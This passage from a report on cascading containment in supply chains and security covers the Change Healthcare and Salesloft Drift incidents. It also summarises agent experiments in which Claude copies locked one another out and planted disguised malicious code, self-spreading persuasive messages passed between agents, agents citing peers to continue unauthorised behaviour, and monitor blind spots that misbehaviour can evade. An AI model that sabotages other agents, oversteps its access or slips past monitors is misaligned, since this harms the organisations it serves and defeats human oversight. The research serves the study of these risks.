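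UnitedHealth's chief executive described the attack to a Senate committee in *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (2024). On 12 February 2024 criminals used stolen credentials to enter through a remote-access portal that did not require a second proof of identity. They moved through the network and copied data, and on 21 February they released ransomware that made Change's systems unusable by encrypting them. UnitedHealth did not yet know how the criminals had got in, so it cut all connections to Change's data centres.

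Witty called the shutdown "extremely disruptive" but right, because the malware never spread to Optum's other systems or to any customer. The shutdown may well have prevented that spread, but the criminals may also have had no way to go further, and nobody can now check which is true.

The next day, the American Hospital Association's *UnitedHealth Group’s Change Healthcare Experiencing Cyberattack that Could Impact Health Care Providers* (2024) recommended that exposed healthcare organisations also consider disconnecting from the whole of Optum until someone had independently judged it safe. The association had no reports of trouble in the rest of Optum, and Change had said it believed the problem was limited to its own systems. The advisory's stated reason for recommending these disconnections was that Change had noticed an outside threat and disconnected itself to protect its partners.

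The advice soon changed. On the afternoon of 23 February, Change began saying that it was highly confident in the rest of Optum. A day later, in *UnitedHealth Group’s Change Healthcare’s Continued Cyberattack Impacting Health Care Providers and Patients* (2024), the American Hospital Association advised hospitals to consider disconnecting from the affected applications, but to weigh the harm of cutting off those that still worked.

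By 26 February, UnitedHealth had vouched for Optum's network in writing. That day Health-ISAC, through which health organisations share information about threats, issued *Change Healthcare / Optum Network Connectivity and Additional Recommendations* (2024), which urged members to reconsider immediately whether to stay disconnected from Optum. It warned that hospitals without the connection could lose electronic prescribing and prior authorisation, the process of getting an insurer's approval before a procedure. There seems to be no count of how many hospitals had disconnected.

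In the same bulletin, Health-ISAC repeated a security firm's claim that the attackers had used a flaw in ScreenConnect, a remote-desktop program. It warned that nobody could confirm this yet, but it also sent the related internet addresses to members' automated threat feeds. Witty later said the attackers had got in through a different product, Citrix. The addresses may still have belonged to real attackers exploiting ScreenConnect elsewhere, so blocking them was not necessarily a mistake. But a security agent using the feed might have received the addresses without the warning that people could read in the bulletin.

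### Three causes of one outage

The American Hospital Association (2024) surveyed about 1,000 hospitals between 9 and 12 March. Of these, 94% reported financial harm and 74% reported direct effects on patient care. More than 80% said the attack had affected their cash flow, and nearly 60% of those put the effect on revenue at $1 million a day or more. These figures combine the harm from the ransomware, UnitedHealth's shutdown and the hospitals' own disconnections.

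The ransomware would have stopped much of Change's service even if nobody had disconnected. The criminals also stole data on 100 million people, by the company's October 2024 count, and the disconnections did not cause that theft. UnitedHealth's shutdown also took down any systems that the ransomware had not reached. Witty referred to "many Change environments" but gave no breakdown, so how much the shutdown added to the outage is unknown.

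Customers who cut their links to Change probably did themselves little immediate harm, because its services were already down. Emory Healthcare, a hospital system in Georgia, disconnected at once. According to AJC, an Atlanta newspaper, its staff then did more insurance checks by hand and printed some prescriptions they would normally have sent electronically. They would have had to do most of this even if Emory had stayed connected. Disconnecting could do more harm by cutting off Optum services that still worked, or by delaying the return to normal once Change was running again.

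Hospitals' dependence on Change made all three causes worse. In the survey, 67% called it difficult or very difficult to switch to another clearinghouse (a company that passes claims to insurers), according to Becker's Hospital Review's *94% of hospitals take financial hit from Change hack*. Separately, 81% said their workarounds had been only somewhat successful. The American Hospital Association also blames exclusivity clauses in Change's contracts, although it represents the hospitals that signed them.

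### Who reconnects first

UnitedHealth restored Change's services in stages. Witty testified that 99% of the pharmacies that had used Change could process claims again by 7 March. The main software for hospital claims returned in the week of 25 March, and other products followed until the end of April, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Information on the Change Healthcare Cyber Response*. KFF Health News' *Change Healthcare's Claims Center Is Back Online Months After Cyberattack* (2024) reported that the company's clearinghouse platform did not return until November.

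The company had to convince its customers as well as itself that the restored systems were safe. UnitedHealth Group says it rebuilt the claims services from clean backups and had several security firms scan them. One firm, Bishop Fox, tried to break in from outside. No service could return until Mandiant or Palo Alto Networks, two firms that investigate intrusions, had cleared it. Customers could then ask for the firms' documents and decide for themselves.

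This still left a coordination problem. In late March, McKnight's reported that UnitedHealth was urging insurers to return, because claims could flow normally again only with a "critical mass" of them connected. A claim gets through only if both the hospital and the insurer have reconnected. If half of the hospitals and half of the insurers return, and their claims are spread evenly, only a quarter of claims get through. If 80% of each return, 64% do. The first to return therefore take on whatever risk remains for little benefit, much like the first trading firms to return in 2010.

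Some customers took much longer to reconnect than the repairs alone would suggest. CarePartners of Connecticut, an insurer, suspended its link after the attack and connected to another of Optum's clearinghouses on 23 April, as it announced in *Claims submission connectivity established with RelayHealth*. In the meantime, medical practices could submit claims through other clearinghouses or on paper. UHIN, a clearinghouse that also disconnected at once, stored the claims meant for Change to send later.

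In the March survey, 60% of hospitals said they would need two weeks to three months to return to normal once Change was fully working. These answers must have been forecasts, since the main claims software was still down when the survey closed.

### The Salesloft Drift tokens

Salesloft sells a platform for managing sales calls and emails, as well as Drift, a chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Drift connects to 58 other tools, according to CyberScoop, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Each customer grants Drift access tokens, digital keys that let it enter these tools without a password. In 2025 attackers stole the tokens from Drift's systems.

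The sequence below combines accounts from *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Salesforce's *Unusual Activity in a Third Party Connected App* (2025) and Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–18 August | Attackers use stolen tokens to copy data from companies' Salesforce accounts |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's Salesforce tokens, and Salesloft asks customers to reconnect |
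| 28 August | Salesforce disables its connection to Drift for every customer |
| 28 August | Google confirms the theft of tokens for Drift's email tool and disables Drift's connection to Google Workspace |
| 28 August | Salesforce disables its connections to all other Salesloft products |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| 7 September | Salesforce reconnects Salesloft's products, except Drift |
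| 16 September | Drift returns, with some of its connections still to follow |

Google said the attackers may have targeted more than 700 companies, according to The Record. The disconnections affected more companies than the theft did. Salesforce first cut off every customer that used Drift, whether or not the attackers had taken that customer's data. Later that day it also cut off customers of Salesloft's main platform, including any that had never used Drift.

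Mandiant later searched that platform and found no sign of compromise beyond limited reconnaissance, so in hindsight Salesforce had disconnected a healthy system. The decision was reasonable, because attackers had been inside Salesloft's code repositories between March and June and nobody yet knew how far they had got. Salesloft's request on 20 August that customers reconnect looks less reasonable, because Mandiant dates the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September. Customers were therefore giving Drift new tokens while the intrusion was still under way. Salesloft has not reported any theft of the new tokens.

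While the connection was down, Salesloft's users could still call and email potential customers, but records no longer passed between Salesloft and Salesforce. Rules triggered by changes in Salesforce did not run, and sales forecasts were out of date or unavailable. Salesloft's AI agents kept working from the last data they had received. A security agent in the same position might keep judging a partner by a week-old list of that partner's servers.

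The disconnection also looked like a fault at first. Salesforce announced it at 3:16 p.m. Eastern time. At 3:59 p.m., Salesloft's public outage log, *Salesforce Integrations* (2025), recorded that the company was investigating "disconnects and sync errors". The log did not give the cause until 6:42 p.m. Salesloft's engineers may have known sooner, but for almost three hours a partner's agent that read only this log could not have known that the disconnection was deliberate containment.

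Reconnection took ten days, and even then data did not sync for every customer. While the two systems were running separately, one salesperson might have changed a customer's phone number in Salesforce while a colleague entered a different one in Salesloft. Salesloft's staff had to help each customer reconcile its records before synchronisation could resume.

Salesforce used the same remedy in June 2026, when it detected unusual activity involving an app made by Klue. It disabled the app's connection for all customers, as it announced in *Third-Party App Integration Disabled* (2026).

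Neither Change nor Drift set off a long chain of containment actions. Google had its own evidence of stolen tokens, so it was probably not reacting to Salesforce. Change's shutdown caused many customers to disconnect, but there is no sign that their disconnections caused others. The feedback gain describes this pattern poorly because it is an average. If one supplier's shutdown leads 1,000 customers to disconnect and the chain then stops, the 1,001 actions cause an average of just under one further response each, even though the first action caused all 1,000. A false positive at a supplier like Change could therefore do enormous damage in a single round, while the same mistake at one hospital might affect hardly anyone else.

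### Certificates, packages and addresses

Other containment actions can similarly affect outside organisations. Websites prove their identity with certificates, which the company that issued them can revoke. In July 2024 the issuer DigiCert discovered that it had left an underscore out of a check on who controlled a domain. Industry rules required it to revoke more than 83,000 certificates within 24 hours, although no attack had taken place. Some operators of critical systems could not replace theirs in time, and DigiCert gave them a few more days.

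Programmers build software from shared packages, and a site that distributes a package can quarantine it. In March 2024, after an engineer found a back door in the compression tool XZ Utils, GitHub disabled the project's public code repository. This limited access to the dangerous code, but it also took a convenient copy away from people studying the back door.

Blocking addresses is riskier when many companies share a supplier. The list of attackers' addresses that Larsen and colleagues published for the Drift thefts includes one at Amazon Web Services and one at DigitalOcean, both cloud providers. Such providers can give an address to a new customer after the old one leaves, so a permanent block may eventually affect an innocent customer. In April 2018, Russia's communications regulator blocked millions of Amazon and Google addresses to censor the messaging app Telegram, and many unrelated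 services stopped working.

### The same decisions in seconds

Both incidents also show why companies want faster containment. The Drift thefts went on for ten days, and the companies revoked the tokens two days after the last known theft. An agent that revoked them on the first day could have prevented most of the losses. At Change, the ransomware came nine days after the break-in. In both cases, however, the slow part was noticing the attack, and an agent that responds within a second can't help until something alerts it.

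It is less clear that customers would have benefited from disconnecting faster. Change gave its firmer assurance about Optum two days after the ransomware attack, and the hospital association narrowed its advice the day after that. Agents that cut every Optum link within seconds would have acted before either was available. The association's first advisory also told hospitals to prepare to work without Optum. People can do that before they disconnect, but an agent might disconnect while a pharmacist was halfway through a prescription.

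Faster responses could also set off a second round of responses, which did not happen in 2024. UnitedHealth moved transactions to Change's competitors so that claims could still be processed. If thousands of customers had switched within the same minute, a competitor's security agent would have received a flood of traffic from unfamiliar senders and might have blocked it as an attack. This is speculation, but moving work elsewhere has overloaded healthy systems, as at AWS in 2025.

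The American Hospital Association now advises hospitals to decide in advance who may disconnect them from the internet and which "triggers" would justify it. A trigger precise enough for a night manager to follow may be precise enough for software, but a manager might notice that the situation doesn't fit the rule. The association also tells hospitals to map which clinical services would stop if they disconnected, and an agent would need that map even more than a manager.

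Agents would do much less to shorten the outages. Hospitals waited about 33 days for Change's main claims software, so disconnecting a day earlier or later would have made little difference to that wait. Engineers would still have had to rebuild the servers, and hospitals would have had few alternatives.

Proving that a system is safe would also remain slow. Salesloft said on the first day that its main platform showed no sign of compromise, but restoring the connection took ten days. That may be the best available estimate of how long a healthy supplier would stay cut off, although a false alarm with no real breach nearby should be quicker to clear up. Outside investigators could also become a bottleneck. Mandiant worked on both incidents. If a cascade left forty companies waiting for clearance and investigators could handle ten at a time, taking ten days for each group, the last group would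 wait forty days.

Agents could speed up some of this work, such as scanning servers and reconciling records. But they could not rely on a supplier's own assurance that it was safe, because an attacker who controlled the supplier's systems could send the same message. UnitedHealth's customers could rely on documents from outside firms. Agents would need evidence that is equally hard to fake before they could reconnect as quickly as they had disconnected.

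## What experiments with interacting AI agents show

People made most of the decisions to disconnect Change Healthcare and Drift. A security agent built on a language model could consider more evidence than a fixed rule, and might guess that a partner's server has gone quiet because of a backup. That would make cascades rarer. But it might also judge harmless behaviour to be hostile, or make the same mistake as the agents at other companies. Researchers have tested several of these possibilities, mostly with agents that write software or trade.

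### Three agents with conflicting orders

An experiment in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, shows how quickly agents can mistake one another for attackers. Researchers asked three copies of one of Anthropic's Claude models to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first, no copy knew about the others. Each run lasted four hours, and the researchers did 120 runs for each model.

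With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another's accounts, wrote scripts that kept finding and stopping the others' programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. Their suspicions were wrong at first, when each agent was only following its orders, but became correct once the agents were sabotaging one another. The supply-chain example doesn't reach mutual sabotage, but it starts with the same misreading of another agent's ordinary work.

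Some of these steps were effectively containment actions. An agent that won by force did so by revoking the others' access, for example by removing their administrator rights or blocking their remote logins.

Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, whereas 98% of runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many of the truces, the agents worked out that the others simply had different orders, removed their malicious code and asked a person to step in. But in some Mythos runs, one agent locked the others out and only later restored their access. If the agents belonged to different companies, even a short lockout could give a third agent time to react.

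The agents in the experiment had more reason to fight than most security agents would. Their instructions were incompatible, and they could change one another's access to the same machine. A distributor and a manufacturer both want the parts to arrive, and their agents normally can't control each other's servers. But it was also easier for the coding agents to end a conflict, because they could leave messages in the shared code. A manufacturer's agent that has just cut its link to the distributor may have no way to send a message to the distributor's agent.

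Even when agents can talk to each other, they may not share the facts that matter. In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while the facts that favoured the right one were split among them. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models only 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

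The engineer's rescheduled backup is a fact of this kind, since only the distributor knows about it. A channel between companies would prevent the cascade only if the distributor's agent reported the backup and the other agents gave that report more weight than their own alarming evidence.

Anthropic also saw agents overload a service they shared. The agents had to submit jobs to a queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote programs that tried the queue 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the queue accepted 117 jobs. This resembles a retry storm, but the agents may just have had the same idea at the same time, as copies of one model often do. When 30 copies started building a game together, 18 created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name.

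### Different models, similar mistakes

Companies that buy security agents from different vendors might expect the agents to make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models make different mistakes, using multiple-choice questions from two public collections. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

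| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Two models from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points in the first collection and 7 in the second. More accurate models also agreed more, even if they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong.

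Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are tempting to anyone, including people. A more serious problem is that the result is hard to apply to security. A multiple-choice question has several wrong answers, but a harmless event has only one wrong verdict, "attack", so two agents that both misjudge it always agree. The agreement rates suggest that models share habits of reasoning, but they don't show how often agents would misjudge the same event, which is what matters for a cascade.

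Kim and colleagues also simulated up to 20 employers separately ranking job applicants, each with a randomly chosen language model, and interviewing the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with only about 0.3% if the employers had ranked them at random. The 20% is not a measure of error, because perfect judges who agreed on merit would all have interviewed the same quarter of applicants and left the other 75% without an interview. Companies whose agents rank partners by how suspicious they look might similarly all cut off the same one.

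In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied trading decisions instead of exam questions. They gave seven models 64 scenarios that varied the gap between a share's price and its true value, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' opinions. They then removed the part of each model's response that the price gap explained, and measured how closely what remained matched across the 21 pairs of models. More capable models matched more closely. Having the same provider made no significant difference, though 21 pairs are too few to rule out the small effect that Kim and colleagues found.

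These leftover responses are not necessarily mistakes, but they matter because similar ones do not cancel out. If N models each have leftover variance σ², and the average correlation between two models is ρ, the variance of their average response is

(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ².

Only the first term shrinks as N grows. Ross and colleagues measured σ² at 0.021 and ρσ² at 0.010. By this formula, averaging 100 such models would leave a variance of about 0.010, compared with 0.0002 for 100 independent models.

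Similar behaviour can be useful. The researchers simulated a market in which language models traded alongside programs that bought and sold at random. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The price followed the true value more closely as the models' share of the market grew, whether the models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite.

Then the researchers gave every agent the same eight false comments each round, saying that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. When language models made up the whole market, pricing errors reached five to seven times the baseline. Every order had moved the price towards the true value when the comments were neutral, but with the false comments only 42% of Sonnet's orders did, compared with 54% of Haiku's and 68% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate,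 so the test partly measures how readily they follow instructions. Even so, the agreement among agents that had steadied the market now made its pricing errors larger. Similarly, the automated news readers of 2013 were useful until the source they shared was wrong.

### Shared models or shared rules

Spreading customers across more AI providers is one possible way to reduce the risk from similar models. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) finds that it helps against one kind of failure but hardly at all against another. The study simulates a stock market in which AI advisers manage money for many clients. The advisers are equations, not running language models, but Kohli based them partly on real measurements, including the correlation that Ross and colleagues found.

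One result is an estimate of how many independent opinions such a market contains. With very many clients, it approaches

1 / [(1 − h)(ρ + (1 − ρ)H)].

Here H is the chance that two random clients use the same provider, ρ is the part of a model's view that all providers share, and h is the part that depends on the individual client. Kohli sets H at 0.66, based on chatbot usage in September 2026, and uses 0.48 for ρ and 0.4 for h. With these values, millions of advisers amount to about two independent investors. If every client had a different provider, H would be close to zero, and the number of independent investors would rise only to about 3.5.

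Kohli next gave some advisers falsely pessimistic information for five days and measured how far share prices fell as a result.

| Who received the false information | Largest fall in the index |
|---|---|
| One of ten equal providers | 0.19% |
| A provider with 40% of the advisers | 0.67% |
| A provider with about 80% of the advisers | 1.05% |
| Every provider | 1.22% to 1.28% |

A wider choice of providers therefore limits the damage when one of them fails, but it changed the worst selling during ordinary market-wide sell-offs by only 0.2%. That selling came mainly from the advisers' automatic rules, such as selling when volatility rises or when a client's losses pass 15%. Giving advisers different rule settings, spreading their trades over time and adding an automatic brake on their combined trading reduced the worst selling by 63%.

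The selling seems to have been mostly a common-cause failure. Kohli estimated a feedback gain of only 0.06, even under harsher conditions in which every adviser used the rules and prices fell in proportion to sales. Across 240 simulated markets, a measure that left out the gain predicted severe selling just as well as one that included it. However, the model runs in one-day steps, so it cannot represent a chain of reactions that takes minutes, like the one in 2010.

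*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* reports a simulation in which reacting to prices did much more harm. Adding 400 agents that sold as prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2%, about the size of the 2010 crash, to 17.3%, without an attacker or a false headline. The two simulations use different markets and rules, so they do not contradict each other, but neither provides an estimate of amplification that could be applied to security.

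Kohli's distinction does apply to security agents. Forty companies could buy agents built on forty different models and still tell all of them to cut off any partner that has been silent for 30 seconds. The data centres in Virginia had this problem without any AI involved. Giving each company's agents a slightly different limit would take almost no effort and would keep them from all acting in the same second.

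### What more monitors cannot see

Agents could also watch one another for mistakes. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two economists in the US Federal Reserve System, prove that adding monitors does not help against behaviour that leaves no trace in anything the monitors observe. They write mainly about financial agents, but the theorem is general.

The theorem describes an agent by a list of measurements, X, such as how many files it deletes and how much access it has. Left alone, these drift back towards normal at rates set by a matrix A. When the agent starts to misbehave, a constant push μ is added. The monitors have two ways to notice. They observe some combination of the measurements, written HₓX, and some combination of the push itself, Hₐμ, for instance by reading the agent's planned actions. After time t, misbehaviour has changed the average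 of the first kind of observation by

Hₓ(tμ − (t²/2)Aμ + (t³/6)A²μ − …).

If Hₐμ is not zero, the monitors can detect the misbehaviour at once. If it is zero but one of the terms HₓAⁿμ is not, they can detect it only after it has spread to something they measure. If Hₐμ and every HₓAⁿμ are zero, they can never detect it, even with more monitors of the same kinds, more frequent checks or less noisy measurements.

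This conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- Between disasters, the measurements follow a linear equation with normally distributed noise.
- Misbehaviour changes only the average push. If it also changed the amount of noise or the rate of sudden disasters, monitors might notice that instead.
- The checks are not timed so that they always miss a regular oscillation.

Nagaraj and Lee describe a coding agent whose monitors all count destructive operations but don't check what those operations affect. If the agent switched from deleting scratch files to deleting the main version of the code at the same rate, even a hundred such monitors would detect nothing unusual. One monitor that checked the targets could detect the switch.

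The theorem can apply even when the monitors don't share a model, because monitors from ten vendors could all ignore the same thing. Monitors built on one model could still observe different things, but sharing a model or a data feed makes a common blind spot more likely. Nagaraj and Lee note that one forged log could blind every monitor that reads it. They also have a separate result for misbehaviour that monitors can observe only through shared noise. Extra monitors add a limited amount in that case because the shared noise does not average out, just as correlated traders do not.

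The same reasoning applies to false positives. If a backup and a theft produce identical traffic, agents that watch only traffic cannot tell them apart, no matter how many there are, but a single agent that can read the distributor's backup schedule could.

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that the financial system needs to depend less on any single model. Kohli disputes part of this, since a wider choice of providers did not reduce market-wide selling in the simulation. Nagaraj and Lee also warn that if agents defer to one another more in a crisis, they can all move together even if no two of them share a model. Researchers can test how readily language models defer.

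### Language models that trusted their own clues

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated an experiment in which 32 finance professionals in London had traded an imaginary asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private clue that is right 70% of the time, sees what earlier traders did, and decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing. A trader who ignores the clue and follows the majority is herding.

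The researchers replaced the professionals with four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. In the first version, prices fully reflect earlier trades, so following the clue is always the profitable choice. The models did so in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. In the second version, prices respond too little to earlier trades, so herding can be profitable. The models followed their clues in 97% of these decisions and the professionals in 51%. The professionals disregarded their clues and bought or sold anyway in about 20% of decisions. The models did this in only 0% to 9% of decisions, and when they did, they traded against the crowd.

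The models' explanations suggest that they resisted the crowd partly because they paid too little attention to it, which makes the result less reassuring. In nearly two-thirds of the explanations, they valued the asset using the clue alone. In one round, four traders in a row had sold and the price was down to 15.52. An agent with a bad clue calculated that the asset had a 30% chance of being worth 100, valued it at 30 and bought.

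The researchers then told the models when herding would be profitable. With this information, the models herded in 47% of decisions in the second version, and their average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. A company that trains its agents for profit may therefore get agents that herd more. *Machine Spirits* (2026), a study of language models in simulated asset markets, likewise warns that models seeking higher earnings may make markets more volatile.

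The models also had trouble when a familiar signal changed its meaning. When red stood for good news and green for bad, they did the exact opposite of what the signal implied in about a quarter of decisions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so every time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was hardly affected, so newer models may have less of this problem. Failed logins are a similar signal, because they usually suggest an attack but mean something else after a partner's server has been isolated.

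For security cascades, the more important limitation is that a computer drew each private clue, so no trader's action could change anyone else's clue. In the supply chain, each agent's evidence results from another agent's action. The freight company's agent would still shut down the login service if it trusted its own evidence, which Hansen and Lee would count as rational. Their results are therefore better evidence against the risk that agents will copy each other's verdicts, as antivirus vendors did, than against the risk that agents' responses will amplify a cascade.

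### Persuasion, and how to stop it

Agents can also influence one another through messages. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried to create ideas that agents would adopt and pass on. In one test, six agents worked on a software project, and the researchers gave one of them an ideology to spread. A message promoting AI supremacy over people persuaded some agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but none running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4.

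In a second test, agents met in pairs and then lost their memory of the conversation, except for what they had saved in files. The messages asked an agent to do something, such as run an unknown script, and to pass the request on. Agents that had saved the message in the file that holds their standing instructions converted the next agent 55% of the time, compared with 17% for agents that had saved it elsewhere.

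The researchers point out that an idea that converts each new agent with probability p can spread exponentially once each converted agent meets more than 1/p others, which is when the feedback gain exceeds 1. Two meetings per agent would be enough at a conversion probability of 55%, and six at 17%.

Those rates come from messages the researchers had refined over many rounds to spread. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions stopped the messages almost completely, even after the researchers tried to refine them to get past it. Some warned agents persuaded converted ones to delete the message. The same methods also failed on a simulated social network, where agents were more suspicious and other posts diluted the message. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson calls the risk "currently easy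 to mitigate".

In a 2026 incident at OpenAI that Anderson also describes, agents cited their peers' conduct as a reason to continue unauthorised behaviour. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) offers the possible explanation that an agent that would rarely invent a harmful shortcut may readily follow one that another agent has started. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026), preventing a belief from taking hold in a group was easier than removing it afterwards.

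A warning works because an agent can refuse a message, so it would do much less for the manufacturer's agent, which received none. The nearest equivalent would be to tell the agent that a partner's silence may result from a containment action, and that it should check before cutting the link. Anthropic's tests suggest that the newest models might use such an instruction well. In those tests, one of four sources sometimes lied about conditions on a route. Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62% as the lies became more frequent.

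### Defenders that share a network

None of these experiments used agents that defend a network. The CAGE Challenges do include such agents, and one challenge assigns a separate agent to each network zone. It could show whether containment in one zone makes the agent in the next zone react. But its agents are meant to coordinate, whereas the companies in a supply chain have separate owners and logs, and nobody in charge of them all. It is unclear whether anyone has tested security agents that belong to separate organisations.

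Such a test would not be hard to design. Researchers could build several simulated companies that share a login service and exchange data, and give each a security agent that can see only its own company's systems. They would make one agent isolate a healthy server in a randomly chosen half of the runs, then compare the number of containment actions in the two halves. If the mistake led to an average of T extra actions, counting the mistake itself, and the gain were constant and below 1, the gain would be 1 − 1/T. An average of five extra actions would therefore mean a gain of 0.8.

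*When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) applies a similar method to opinions, measuring how far an agent's stated opinion moves when a neighbour's changes. It also warns that this influence has to be measured again in groups, because a figure from one pair of agents may not hold when an agent has several neighbours. A test with two companies might therefore miss a cascade that appears with ten.

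The researchers would also need to vary the login service's spare capacity. Running the test once with identical agents and once with agents from different vendors would show how much of any cascade came from monoculture. Giving the mixed-vendor agents identical thresholds, and then different ones, would show whether cascades come from sharing a model or sharing thresholds.

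## What the cases share and where security differs from markets

The incidents in markets, networks, power grids and security had different owners and very different costs. The table compares how they unfolded.

| Case | Trigger | What the responders observed | What they did | How the effect reached others | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US flash crash, 2010 | A large sale in a thin market | Falling prices and doubtful data | Sold, or paused their own trading | Lower prices and fewer buyers | A five-second halt in futures, and later the return of buyers for shares |
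| False AP report, 2013 | A hijacked Twitter account | A headline | Sold shares | Everyone read the same report | A denial |
| US fund halts, August 2015 | Steep falls abroad | Large price moves and missing prices | Halted funds, or stopped trading them | Arbitrageurs could not value the funds | Repeated reopenings during the morning |
| China's trading halts, January 2016 | A falling index | A closure coming nearer | Sold before the market shut | A lower index | The regulator suspended the rule |
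| Crypto liquidations, October 2025 | News about tariffs | Customers short of collateral | Sold the customers' positions | Lower prices on other exchanges | Few vulnerable positions remained |
| Route flap damping | One failed link | Several routing messages | Ignored a working route | Further withdrawals | Penalties faded |
| Malformed routing message, 2010 | An unusual announcement | Corrupt data | Closed whole sessions | Routers forwarded the message | RIPE NCC withdrew the route |
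| Virginia data centres, 2024 | A short circuit | Repeated voltage dips | Moved to backup power | The same dips reached every site | The dips ended, and staff reconnected sites by hand |
| Amazon load balancers, 2025 | Late network settings | Failed health checks | Removed healthy machines | Overloaded checks ran late and removed more capacity | Engineers switched off automatic failover |
| Antivirus verdicts, 2010 | One false verdict | Other engines' verdicts | Flagged a harmless file | Vendors copied one another | Each vendor had to recheck the file |
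| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Ransomware | A supplier's shutdown and warnings about it | Disconnected | Services stopped | Outside firms cleared the rebuilt systems |
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Stolen tokens | Misuse of the tokens | Cut off every customer's connection | Customers shared one platform | An investigation and a staged return |

In most of these cases, the responders could detect the effects of an action but not the action itself. Trading firms saw prices fall but not the fund's instructions to its program, and routers received new paths but no report of the broken link. They had to act on an assumed cause, usually one that would have been right on an ordinary day.

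The cases differed more in how they ended. Stops designed in advance worked within seconds, like the futures halt, or within about an hour, like the fading of routing penalties. When people had to diagnose the problem first, it often lasted hours or weeks. The 2013 report was an exception because AP could simply deny it.

Several rows describe events that combined a cascade with a common-cause failure. The few available estimates of the gain are low, at roughly 0.37 for the Virginia data centres in July 2026 and 0.2 for a single cryptocurrency exchange. Nobody seems to have measured the gain among security agents, but a simple model shows what it would depend on.

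### A model of responding agents

Suppose that k other agents can see each containment action, and that each of them responds with an action of its own with probability q. One action then leads to kq further actions on average, so the feedback gain is kq. Those lead to (kq)² more, and so on. If kq is below 1, the expected total, including the first action, is

1 + kq + (kq)² + … = 1 / (1 − kq).

The table uses k = 40, the number of firms that lost contact in the supply-chain example.

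| Probability of responding (q) | Gain (kq) | Average total of actions | Mistakes that set off no response | Mistakes that set off a runaway cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 67% | None |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 45% | None |
| 0.03 | 1.2 | No limit | 30% | 32% |

The difference between 2% and 3% determines whether a runaway cascade is possible, yet a company could hardly tell the two rates apart. By the usual statistical standards, it would need records of about 1,700 actions by partners, which would take nearly five years to collect if its agent recorded one a day.

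Past experience could also mislead, because about two-thirds of mistakes die out even at a gain of 1.2. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) describes the same split in a model of power failures, where failures at a gain above 1 either die out or spread through much of the network. At a gain of 1 or below, failures become steadily rarer as their size increases, and there is no separate group of very large ones.

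A runaway cascade stops when too few agents are left to keep it going. If each agent acts only once, and the agents that see each action are a random sample of a large population, a cascade that takes hold reaches about 31% of the population at a gain of 1.2 and more than 99.9% at a gain of 8.

Monoculture can produce a gain of 8 for some events without changing the average probability that an agent responds. Suppose agents never respond to nine kinds of event in ten, but a rule they all share makes each of them respond to the tenth kind with probability 0.2. The average probability is still 0.02, but the gain for the tenth kind is 40 × 0.2 = 8, so one action leads to eight more, then 64, then 512. A false alarm of that kind would reach nearly every agent, while the other nine in ten would end after a single action.

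This result depends on each response producing the same kind of event that triggered it. A rule to isolate any partner that goes silent meets that condition, because isolation causes silence. If each response instead produced one of the ten kinds at random, the gain would return to 0.8.

A cascade can also alternate between kinds of event. In the supply chain, silence leads to revoked credentials, which lead to failed logins. Qi, Ju and Sun (2014), in *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes*, study this in power blackouts, where failed lines, lost demand and isolated parts of the grid can cause one another. They estimate how many outages of each type an outage of any given type causes, and arrange the results in a matrix whose largest eigenvalue takes the place of the gain. In simulated blackouts on a standard test grid, the eigenvalue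 was closer to 1 when they included the links between types.

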